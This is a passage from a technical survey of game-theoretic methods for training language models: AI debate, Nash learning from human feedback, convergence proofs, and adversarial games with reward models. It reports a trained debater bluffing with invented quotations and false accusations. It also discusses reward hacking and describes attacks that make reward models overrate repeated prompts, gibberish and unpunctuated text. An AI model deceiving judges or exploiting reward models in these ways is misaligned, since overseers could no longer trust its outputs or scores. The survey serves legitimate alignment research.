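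Bob's advantage can also ruin the training. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote long critiques that won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever she answers, she gains nothing by being right. Limiting his critiques to 50–150 words solved this but also restricted his strategy class. Alice's training therefore doesn't prepare her for longer critiques, including honest ones that need more space to explain a subtle error.

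Bob's bluffing got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. He invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal improved the judge's verdicts and her accuracy, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

Two further experiments concern exploration. In one, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging, though Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to overcome than a learned habit of holding back. In the other, they trained Bob on a fixed set of solutions and rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict. He learned this slowly, although the same model could learn to recognize correct solutions when rewarded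 directly for doing so. A debater may know that an answer is wrong and still take a long time to find an argument that persuades the judge.

### Whether the critic needs training

The case for an equilibrium depends on Bob improving along with Alice. Kenton and colleagues think this is essential, because in preliminary experiments a critic that never learned was no better than no critic.

A 2026 study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, replaced training with selection. For each of 28 coding, logic and formal-proof questions, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. They then calculated how often the solver, Alice, would be right if she picked the best-scoring of several solutions and the critic, Bob, replied with the most damaging of several critiques. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking in coding and formal proofs, but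 choosing Bob's best critique instead of a random one made no measurable difference.

This method finds Bob's best response only among the critiques he happened to write. A refutation he produces once in a thousand attempts will be missing from a set of 50 about 95% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning could gradually make it common. The debaters also wrote their critiques without reasoning first, and the study had too few questions to rule out an effect. The two results are therefore compatible, but they leave it unclear how much of debate's benefit comes from the contest and how much from showing the judge a second opinion.

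Two related methods train models to produce work that others can check. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and others, 2024) repeatedly trains a prover to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. The aim is legible reasoning, which would make a judge's work easier but doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. Li and colleagues cite Shao and others (2025), who trained models for mathematical reasoning at large scale, with one model critiquing a proof and another critiquing the critique. This second check could discourage the kind of bluffing that Bob learned. But even if the proofs improved, the models might not have reached an equilibrium, since a new critic might still find a way to win.

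### New opponents for trained debaters

Kenton and colleagues checked whether training had settled by playing each checkpoint of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving, and there was no obvious cycling. Arnesen and colleagues also compared checkpoints from their own training. In both cases the opponents had learned from the same games, so they probably shared many blind spots. The nine-round defender in Go usually beat its old opponents but was still vulnerable to a new one.

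Neither group trained a new opponent against its final model. For Alice and Bob, one new opponent wouldn't be enough to measure the distance from equilibrium, because their game isn't symmetric and nobody knows its value. If a new Bob held Alice to 45% of the votes, that might be the best any Alice could do. The researchers would also have to freeze the old Bob and train a new Alice against him. If she won 60% of the votes, the duality gap would be at least 0.15 (0.60 − 0.45), whatever the value of the game. Comparing the new Alice's accuracy with the old one's would show whether she gained those votes by solving more problems or by finding new ways to fool the judge.

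## Self-play on human preferences

Nash learning from human feedback is a much easier game to analyze than the debate between Alice and Bob, because both players have the same job, which is to give the answer that people prefer. Alice and Bob have different jobs, so nobody knows how often a perfect Alice would win.

### The preference game

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the method as a protocol. Developers start from a set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the response a person preferred and the response the person rejected. They use these to train a preference model $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. (It also depends on the prompt, which the formulas here leave out.) Unlike a reward model, it reads both responses together. The developers then look for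 an equilibrium between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, where the payoff to $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,\,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,\mathcal P(y\succ y').$$

Because this payoff is bilinear, the game has a value if the players can choose any policy, and that value is 1/2. Since $\mathcal P(y\succ y')+\mathcal P(y'\succ y)=1$, every policy scores 1/2 against a copy of itself, so neither player can guarantee more than 1/2 when the other could copy its strategy. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Because the game is symmetric, one model can also play both sides during training.

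### A cycle of preferences

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B wins | 10% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| C wins | 70% | 40% | 50% | 55% |

A policy that always gives the same answer loses to one of the others. At equilibrium, all three answers must do equally well against the mixture. If their probabilities are $a$, $b$ and $c$, this means

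$$0.4\,b=0.2\,c,\qquad 0.1\,c=0.4\,a,\qquad 0.2\,a=0.1\,b,$$

where the coefficients are the winning margins over 50%. The solution is $a=1/7$, $b=2/7$ and $c=4/7$. C gets the most weight because it keeps A in check, and A would otherwise profit from its large margin over B.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each response a score and predicts that $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. No set of scores can describe a cycle. If the developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by their average win rates, with A 0.14 above C and 0.69 above B. The reward model then predicts that 53% of people prefer A to C, but only 30% do. A policy trained on these scores without a KL penalty always answers A, so it loses 70% of its comparisons with C.

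The response that the reward model scores highest also depends on which pairs the developers compared. It is still A if the data has no comparisons of A and C, but it is B without comparisons of A and B, and C without comparisons of B and C. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model largely avoids this problem, because the true probability for one pair doesn't depend on how often other pairs appear in the data. With limited data, though, the preference model's estimates for rarely compared pairs may still be poor.

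A population can have cyclic preferences even if each person is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example in which one third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The 90–60–70 cycle cannot arise this way. A consistent person can hold at most two of the three preferences, so the percentages could add up to no more than 200. They add up to 220, so at least a fifth of people must have cyclic preferences themselves.

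### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, most versions of the game charge each player for moving away from the starting model. The payoff becomes

$$\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy is its own best response, so it satisfies

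$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\mathcal P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. The table shows the cycle's equilibrium for a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time. The last column is the best opponent's win rate when only preferences count.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Best opponent wins |
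|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% | 55.1% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 52% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 58% | 50.4% |
| No penalty | 14% | 29% | 57% | 50% |

With the penalty, the equilibrium policy no longer wins half its comparisons against everyone. What remains is

$$\mathcal P(\pi^*\succ\pi')\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

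At $\beta=0.1$, this bound allows an opponent to win every comparison if its divergence from the starting model exceeds the equilibrium policy's by at least 5. If the equilibrium policy barely differs from the starting model, an opponent can reach that divergence by always giving one answer that the starting model already gives once in 150 attempts.

### Updating against the current policy

The simplest form of self-play trains a best response to the current policy, then a best response to that, and so on. In the cycle, this goes from A to C to B and back to A. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies preference games to image generators, avoids such jumps with a second KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. With only that penalty, each update is

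$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)\big),$$

which raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy. Starting from equal probabilities with $\eta=1$, one update of the cycle gives 36% for A, 30% for B and 34% for C. A gains most at first because B is still common, and C overtakes it later.

SPO and SPPO, two methods from 2024, use updates of this kind. SPO applies reinforcement learning and rewards each response by its win rate against the policy's other samples, while SPPO fits the policy directly to estimated win rates. SPO's guarantee covers the uniform mixture of all the policies from training, according to *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024).

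In the cycle, the latest policy can't converge to the equilibrium unless it starts there. Every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium $\pi^*$, so the update changes the distance from it by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)=\log \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[e^{\eta(\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)-1/2)}\Big].$$

The exponent averages zero because a policy ties with itself. The exponential function is convex, so the expectation is at least 1 and the distance never shrinks.

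### Making the last policy converge

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, repeats three steps. It first mixes the current policy with the starting model:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}.$$

It then measures how often each response beats this mixture, and finally it updates from the mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

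The pull towards the starting model counteracts the drift away from equilibrium. If the step size shrinks over time, the last policy's KL distance from the penalized equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. Reaching a distance below 0.01 therefore takes at most 80,000 updates at $\beta=0.1$ and eight million at $\beta=0.01$.

INPO (2024) plays against the current policy instead of the mixture and avoids estimating win rates. It uses the fact that the difficult normalizing constant cancels when we compare two responses. Without the pull towards the starting model, the update above implies

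$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')}-\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}=\eta\big[\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)-\mathcal P(y'\succ\pi_t)\big].$$

A network can learn this by regression. The developers sample two responses from the current policy, ask which one is better, and train the left-hand side towards $\eta/2$ for the winner over the loser. The individual targets are crude, but they average out to the right-hand side, provided both responses come from the current policy. INPO's last policy converges at a rate of about $1/T$, assuming the policy stays close to the starting model throughout training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that nobody has verified this assumption and that it isn't easy to guarantee.

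EGPO is the extragradient method applied to preferences, with win rates playing the part of the gradient. If $\theta$ is the list of scores that softmax turns into probabilities, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1/2}=(1-\eta\beta)\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,\mathcal P\pi_t,$$
$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,\mathcal P\pi_{t+1/2},$$

where $\mathcal P\pi$ lists each response's win rate against $\pi$. The error bound shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per update, so at $\eta\beta=0.01$ it falls to a hundredth in about 460 updates. Noisy win rates don't slow this down but leave a remaining error proportional to $1/\beta^2$ for a fixed step size. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the target closer to the unpenalized equilibrium but makes this error a hundred times larger.

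Optimistic methods skip the look-ahead step by guessing that the next win rates will equal the previous ones. One of them, ONPO (2025), has a guarantee only for the average policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the last policy of another optimistic method, OMWU, converges to an equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty towards a starting model. After an initial period, the error shrinks exponentially, which optimization researchers call linear convergence.

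The proof needs a full-support equilibrium, one that gives every possible response a positive probability. The cycle has one. But if we add a fourth answer D, a string of gibberish that loses to the other three, every equilibrium gives D zero probability and the theorem no longer applies. A language model can always produce gibberish, so the condition fails for almost any real prompt. Even where it holds, the bound on the initial period grows like $1/\epsilon^6$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that training approaches. With a thousand responses in that equilibrium, this factor is at least $10^{18}$, though Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are far from tight.

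The table also includes MPO, a 2024 method whose last policy converges. The table combines results from Zhou and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Policy covered | Error in the penalized game | Updates for a duality gap of $\delta$ in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Average | Not given | $1/\delta^2$ |
| Nash-MD | Last | Falls like $1/T$ | Not given |
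| INPO | Last | Falls like $1/T$, if training stays near the start | Not given |
| MPO | Last | Shrinks exponentially | $1/\delta^2$ |
| ONPO | Average | Not given | $1/\delta$ |
| EGPO | Last | Shrinks exponentially | $1/\delta$ |
| OMWU | Last | Uses no penalty | $\log(1/\delta)$ after an initial period, with a full-support equilibrium |

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves exponential convergence for another variant that penalizes distance from both the current policy and the starting model. As far as its authors know, the last policy can't converge that fast in general without the penalty on distance from the current policy.

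### From tables to language models

These guarantees assume either a policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for every response, or a network that carries out each update exactly. None covers gradient training of a language model. Most of the methods define the next policy as the solution of an optimization problem, but training can take only a few gradient steps towards that solution before moving on to the next update. Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting errors accumulate. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, SPPO, MPO and ONPO all failed to converge with ten gradient steps per update.

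EGPO and OMWU need only one gradient step on a squared loss, which is exactly the update in the theory when the policy is a table. But the version Chen and colleagues use draws pairs of responses uniformly from all possible responses, and for a language model nearly all of those are gibberish. They tested OMWU on artificial games with 10 responses for tables and 100 for neural networks. It did best in both settings, but they didn't have the resources to try it on a language model.

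Most of the theory also treats the preferences as known. In practice, a method learns only about responses that it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which INPO may need exponentially many comparisons in $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, there is at least a 95% chance that 900 million comparisons will still leave a large duality gap. The policy almost never produces the responses it needs to learn from, as with Bob's specific objections in debate.

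Their remedy, ENPO, trains a separate explorer policy to find opponents in parts of the game that the data cover poorly. Each new comparison is between a response from the explorer and one from an earlier policy. ENPO avoids the exponential growth if the set of possible policies is finite and includes the equilibrium and nearly all the updates the theory requires. A simplified version did better than the other preference-game and RLHF methods that Nan and colleagues tested on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

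Munos and colleagues compared 14 models on summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. They trained the Nash-MD policies using policy gradients against a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, which is not exactly the theoretical algorithm. A separate setting controlled the starting model's weight in the mixture. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a weight of 0 gives ordinary self-play and a weight of 1 gives training against a fixed opponent.

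| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The model with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others, so always choosing it is an equilibrium of the game restricted to these 14 models. A new opponent trained against it might still win. Munos and colleagues intended the experiment as an illustration rather than a fair contest with RLHF, since the two approaches learned from different models of human judgment. The experiment also hardly tests how the method handles cycles, because the judge's preferences among the models in this table almost fit a single ranking. Those preferences are averages over many prompts, though, and could hide cycles on individual ones.

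### Majority rule

The unpenalized equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule known since the 1960s. It is a random choice among options that does at least as well as any other such choice in a majority comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning approximates this rule, while RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model acts like the Borda count, which ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win.

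In their example, five people choose a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across each person's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so RLHF favors red. But a majority prefers blue to either alternative, so the equilibrium is to always answer blue. Without green, RLHF would also choose blue, so its answer depends on an option that nobody ranks first.

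Maura-Rivero and colleagues count both results against RLHF. But one point in red's favor is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. The equilibrium gives those two nothing, and their preferences would count for no more even if blue were far worse for them than for the others. Choosing between the two rules means deciding how much a majority should be able to impose on a minority, and we can't settle that with game theory.

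If there is no overall winner, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside the group. In the cycle with gibberish added, the Smith set is A, B and C. The proof is short. Suppose an equilibrium policy sometimes answers from outside the set. An opponent can imitate the policy but give only its answers from inside the set. The inside answers tie with the opponent on average and the outside ones lose, so the policy scores below 1/2, which an equilibrium policy can't do. (If the policy never answers from inside the set, any response in the set beats it.)

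Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how far the payoff can depart from the true preference probabilities without losing this property. They replace $\mathcal P$ by $\Psi(\mathcal P)$ for some function $\Psi$ that is continuous at 1/2, and assume there are no exact ties. The equilibrium always stays in the Smith set if and only if

$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for all } t,\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12.$$

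A preference model can therefore be wrong about the size of every majority, provided it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers and gives consistent answers when the two responses swap places. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this consistency. Averaging each model's outputs over both orders would fix that.

The size of the majorities still matters inside the Smith set. If the preference model exaggerated every majority in the cycle to 100%, the equilibrium would give each answer a third of the time. The direction of a close vote can matter even more. If the share of people who prefer B to C fell from 60% to 50.1%, the equilibrium would still give B about a third of the time. At 49.9%, C would beat both other answers, and the equilibrium would never give B. Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as changing smoothly with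 the population, which is true within their example but not across a reversal like this one. The KL penalty smooths the jump, but it also gives some probability to every response the starting model can produce, including gibberish.

### Matching the spread of opinion

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the unpenalized equilibrium always gives the first. A developer might instead want a model that gives the two answers in roughly those proportions, which is called preference matching. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference-matching model gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.

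Shi and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, no payoff makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. The assumptions are that the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, that a response always scores the same constant against itself, and that neither rule depends on the number of possible responses $n$. The last assumption is essential. If $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the target probabilities, a payoff of $-\pi_j/\pi_i$ for different responses and $n-1$ for identical ones does make the target an equilibrium. But a language model has too many possible responses for this payoff to be usable in practice.

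The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, the penalized equilibrium favors the majority's answer with odds of $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the majority's margin over 50%. At $\beta=0.25$, the model gives the majority's answer 51% of the time for a 51% majority, 69% for a 70% majority and 83% for a 90% majority. That is close to preference matching, but only because the starting model was neutral. A starting model that gave the first answer nine times as often as the second would still favor it by about nine to one after training on an evenly divided population. A modified version of the RLHF objective achieves preference matching.

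### Preferred, safe and true

Like any average payoff, a win rate gives little information about rare failures. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, add that an answer some people strongly like and others strongly dislike can have the same average as one nearly everyone finds acceptable.

Replacing the average with a risk measure gives more weight to bad outcomes. Developers can apply the measure across opponents' answers, groups of people or prompts. If the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the risk adjustment, the new game still has a unique equilibrium, one policy can play both sides, and the extragradient method converges exponentially. In experiments, safety win rates rose without a significant drop in overall preference. The method helps only with harms that appear in the preference data, and someone has to decide which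 groups and outcomes to track.

False answers that people like are a more basic problem. Most of the human judges that Carro and colleagues studied were wrong before they heard a debate. If the only two answers are the truth and a misconception that most people prefer to it, the unpenalized equilibrium always gives the misconception.

The preference model can also make mistakes that people wouldn't. If it wrongly prefers one strange response to every other, the unpenalized equilibrium of the learned game always gives that response. Better convergence makes this worse because the policy is more likely to find the response.

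### More players, or taking turns

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against a group of opponents, such as its own earlier checkpoints, because training against a single opponent can oscillate. Their update averages the policy's win rates against the members of the group. If all players share a preference model and each maximizes this average, a policy that is a best response to itself in the two-player game is also a best response when all the other players use it. The larger group can therefore make training more stable without changing the equilibrium it aims for. Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ if all players share a preference model. They also tried giving players different preference models to better reflect disagreement among people. This worked well on benchmarks, but they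 have no theoretical guarantee for it.

Pásztor and colleagues make the policies take turns. The leader answers first, and the follower sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Since the follower reacts to the answer itself, the leader gains nothing by randomizing. In the cycle, if the leader answers A, the follower replies with C and the leader wins 30% of comparisons. The leader wins 10% by answering B and 40% by answering C, so it always answers C. The follower replies with B, and if a user asks for an improvement on B, the follower answers A. The three answers then cover the whole cycle, and the user can pick a favorite.

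The leader doesn't always choose from the Smith set. Suppose A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by 90% to 10%, and D loses to each of them by 51% to 49%. The leader chooses D because its worst result is 49%, compared with 10% for each of the others. One could defend D as a compromise, although a majority prefers each of the other three.

In experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues found that the leader did about as well as a policy trained by Nash learning, while the follower consistently beat both that policy and an RLHF policy. The follower could also improve answers from models it hadn't trained with. But the follower has an advantage in these comparisons because it sees a first attempt before it answers.

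## Games between a policy and its reward model

In preference games, the policies learn while the preference model stays fixed, and a policy can win by finding the model's mistakes. Other methods give the policy an opponent that chooses, attacks or replaces the source of its reward. Researchers call all of these methods adversarial, but they are different games.

| Second player | What it chooses | Who moves first | What equilibrium would mean |
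|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward | The reward that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the human comparisons | The policy | No other policy has a better worst case |
| Attacker | Responses that a reward model scores too high | The reward model | The attacker can't find any such responses |
| Critic | A fault in the policy's response | The policy | No policy would give the critic fewer faults to find |
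| Discriminator | The probability that a response is a demonstration | Neither | The policy's responses look like the demonstrations |
| Retrained reward model | New scores that fit human judgments of the policy's latest responses | Neither, unless one player's training anticipates the other's | The scores are right for the policy's own responses, and no other response scores higher |

### Why policies find errors in the reward

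Even a fairly good reward model is prone to reward hacking. Suppose it scores 1,000 equally good responses, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response will be the one with the largest positive error, which will average about 3.2 points, or about 4.9 with a million responses. Training a policy for high scores selects responses in a similar way, so it favors those that the reward model overrates.

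The reward model's errors are also larger on some responses than on others. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces over-optimization to responses that the human comparisons hardly cover. The reward model's scores for these responses are unreliable, and training moves the policy towards the ones it scores too high.

### The worst reward that fits the data

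The remedy of Liu and colleagues is to assume the worst wherever the data leave room for doubt. The policy $\pi$ maximizes and the reward function $r$ minimizes

$$\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(y)-r(y_0)\big]-\eta\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+L(r).$$

Here $y$ is the policy's response and $y_0$ comes from a fixed baseline, such as the responses that people preferred in the data. The objective needs a baseline because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. The adversary can give the policy's responses a low reward, but it is penalized for contradicting the data. $\eta$ sets the trade-off between lowering the reward and fitting the data.

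If the true reward is among the functions the adversary can choose, a policy that does well in the worst case also does well under the true reward. Liu and colleagues prove that, with $N$ comparisons, the equilibrium policy falls short of any rival policy by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, provided the comparisons cover the rival's responses. They don't have to cover every bad response, which would be impossible. But the constants are large. If rewards range from 0 to 5, two policies can't differ by more than 5, and the bound at 95% confidence doesn't fall below 5 until there are more than 20 million comparisons. The larger dataset in the experiments had about 60,000 prompts.

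In this form the policy moves first, so developers would have to find the worst reward for every policy they consider. Letting the reward move first is much easier, because the policy's best response to a given reward has a simple formula. Fan's minimax theorem allows this change of order if the set of reward functions is compact, the objective is continuous in the reward, and the reward functions meet Fan's averaging condition. This condition requires that, for any weighted average of two reward functions, the set contains a third that is at least as good for the adversary under every policy. The theorem's requirement on the policy side is met because the KL penalty keeps the objective concave in the policy.

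A small example shows why the averages matter. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and two reward functions that fit the data equally well. One gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. The starting model and the baseline give each answer half the time, and $\beta=0.1$. Keeping this even split guarantees an average reward of 1/2, which is the best possible worst case. But if the reward function is chosen first and must be one of these two, the policy's best response favors the answer it rewards by about 22,000 to 1. If the other reward function is the true one, this policy's average reward is almost 0.

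Adding the average of the two functions, which gives both answers a reward of 1/2, solves the problem. The adversary now prefers the average, and the policy's best response is to keep splitting its answers evenly. Without the KL penalty, every policy would be a best response to equal rewards, including one that always answers A. The penalty makes the best response unique, so it has to be the policy with the best worst case. This uniqueness lets Liu and colleagues deploy the follower and still have the leader's guarantee.

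A convex set of linear reward functions satisfies the averaging condition, but the set of reward networks of a fixed size generally doesn't. The theorem also lets the policy be any distribution over the responses the starting model can produce.

Once the reward leads, the rest is algebra. The policy's best response is the RLHF solution, $\pi_r(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z_r$, where $Z_r$ is the rescaling factor. Its average reward minus its KL penalty comes to $\beta\log Z_r$. Solving the formula for the reward gives

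$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z_r.$$

When we subtract the baseline's reward, the two $\beta\log Z_r$ terms cancel. Apart from a constant, the adversary's problem is then to minimize

$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_r(y_0)\big]+L\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right).$$

The first term is the supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. The second is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding a supervised loss to DPO therefore has the same effect as making the reward pessimistic. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO). RPO minimizes a single loss, so it can't cycle the way two learners trained against each other can.

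Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is a human preference for the best over the middle one. DPO only has to make the middle response unlikely compared with the best, so a policy that gives the best and worst responses each half the time has a perfect DPO loss. The supervised term rules this policy out by rewarding probability on the best response.

In experiments with two models of about seven billion parameters, DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred responses in its training data, and RPO lowered it much less. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With only 150 test prompts per model, either result could be due to chance, but RPO also scored slightly higher on two standard chat benchmarks.

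### Attacking the reward model

Pessimism leaves the reward model's errors in place and makes the policy avoid them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead search for the errors and correct them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes responses the target reward model overrates.

People can't judge every response during this search, so a second reward model takes their place. If $R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ the second model, the attacker maximizes

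$$\mathbb E\big[R_1(y)-\lambda R_2(y)\big]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad R_1(y)>T.$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. With $\lambda$ around 10, the attacker searches mainly for responses that $R_2$ scores very low, provided that $R_1$ still scores them above average.

In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts, even under a strict criterion that required the target to score the response above average and the larger model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Ordinary over-optimization, with three times the best number of training steps, met this criterion about 1% of the time.

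Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often different judges agreed that the attacked model had preferred the worse of two responses.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

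The attacks exposed a different weakness in each reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Llama 405B's low figure for one target may mean that the attacks also worked on this judge.

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an attack as the worse response and an ordinary answer as the better one. They trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking set in. In the synthetic test, their best performance rose only a little, so the main gain was stability. The procedure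 took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

This result is stronger evidence than a test against old attacks would be, because a new attacker was trained against each repaired model. In Go, newly trained adversaries kept winning. But every Adv-RM attacker used the same search method, which counts a response as a good attack only if $R_2$ rates it badly. The attacker is therefore not rewarded for finding responses that both reward models overrate. An equilibrium would show that the two reward models agree on the responses this search can reach, but both could still be wrong.

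### Nonsense with high scores

Adv-RM's attacker starts as an ordinary language model and writes mostly readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker a wider range of strategies. The attacker writes normally, but a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary then replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores only the scrambled text. The attacker learns from those scores which tokens to write.

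The attack's main target was the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and the attacker's nonsense an average of 43.8. All 800 attacks scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answer, so the attacker's high scores came from specific patterns it had found, not from nonsense in general. In a variant of the attack, the score also depended on length. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, and the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30.

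An ordinary policy probably wouldn't find these responses. It would almost never write one by chance, and a KL penalty would penalize them heavily. Suppose the starting model gives each of a response's 2,048 tokens a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote that response would have a KL divergence of about 14,000, so an extra 26 points of reward would outweigh the penalty only if $\beta$ were below 0.002. The scrambling removes the first obstacle, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty. Their result shows that RLHF's protection against these responses comes much more from the limits on the policy than from the reward model. They suggest training reward models on such attacks but haven't tested this.

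### Defenses against several attacks at once

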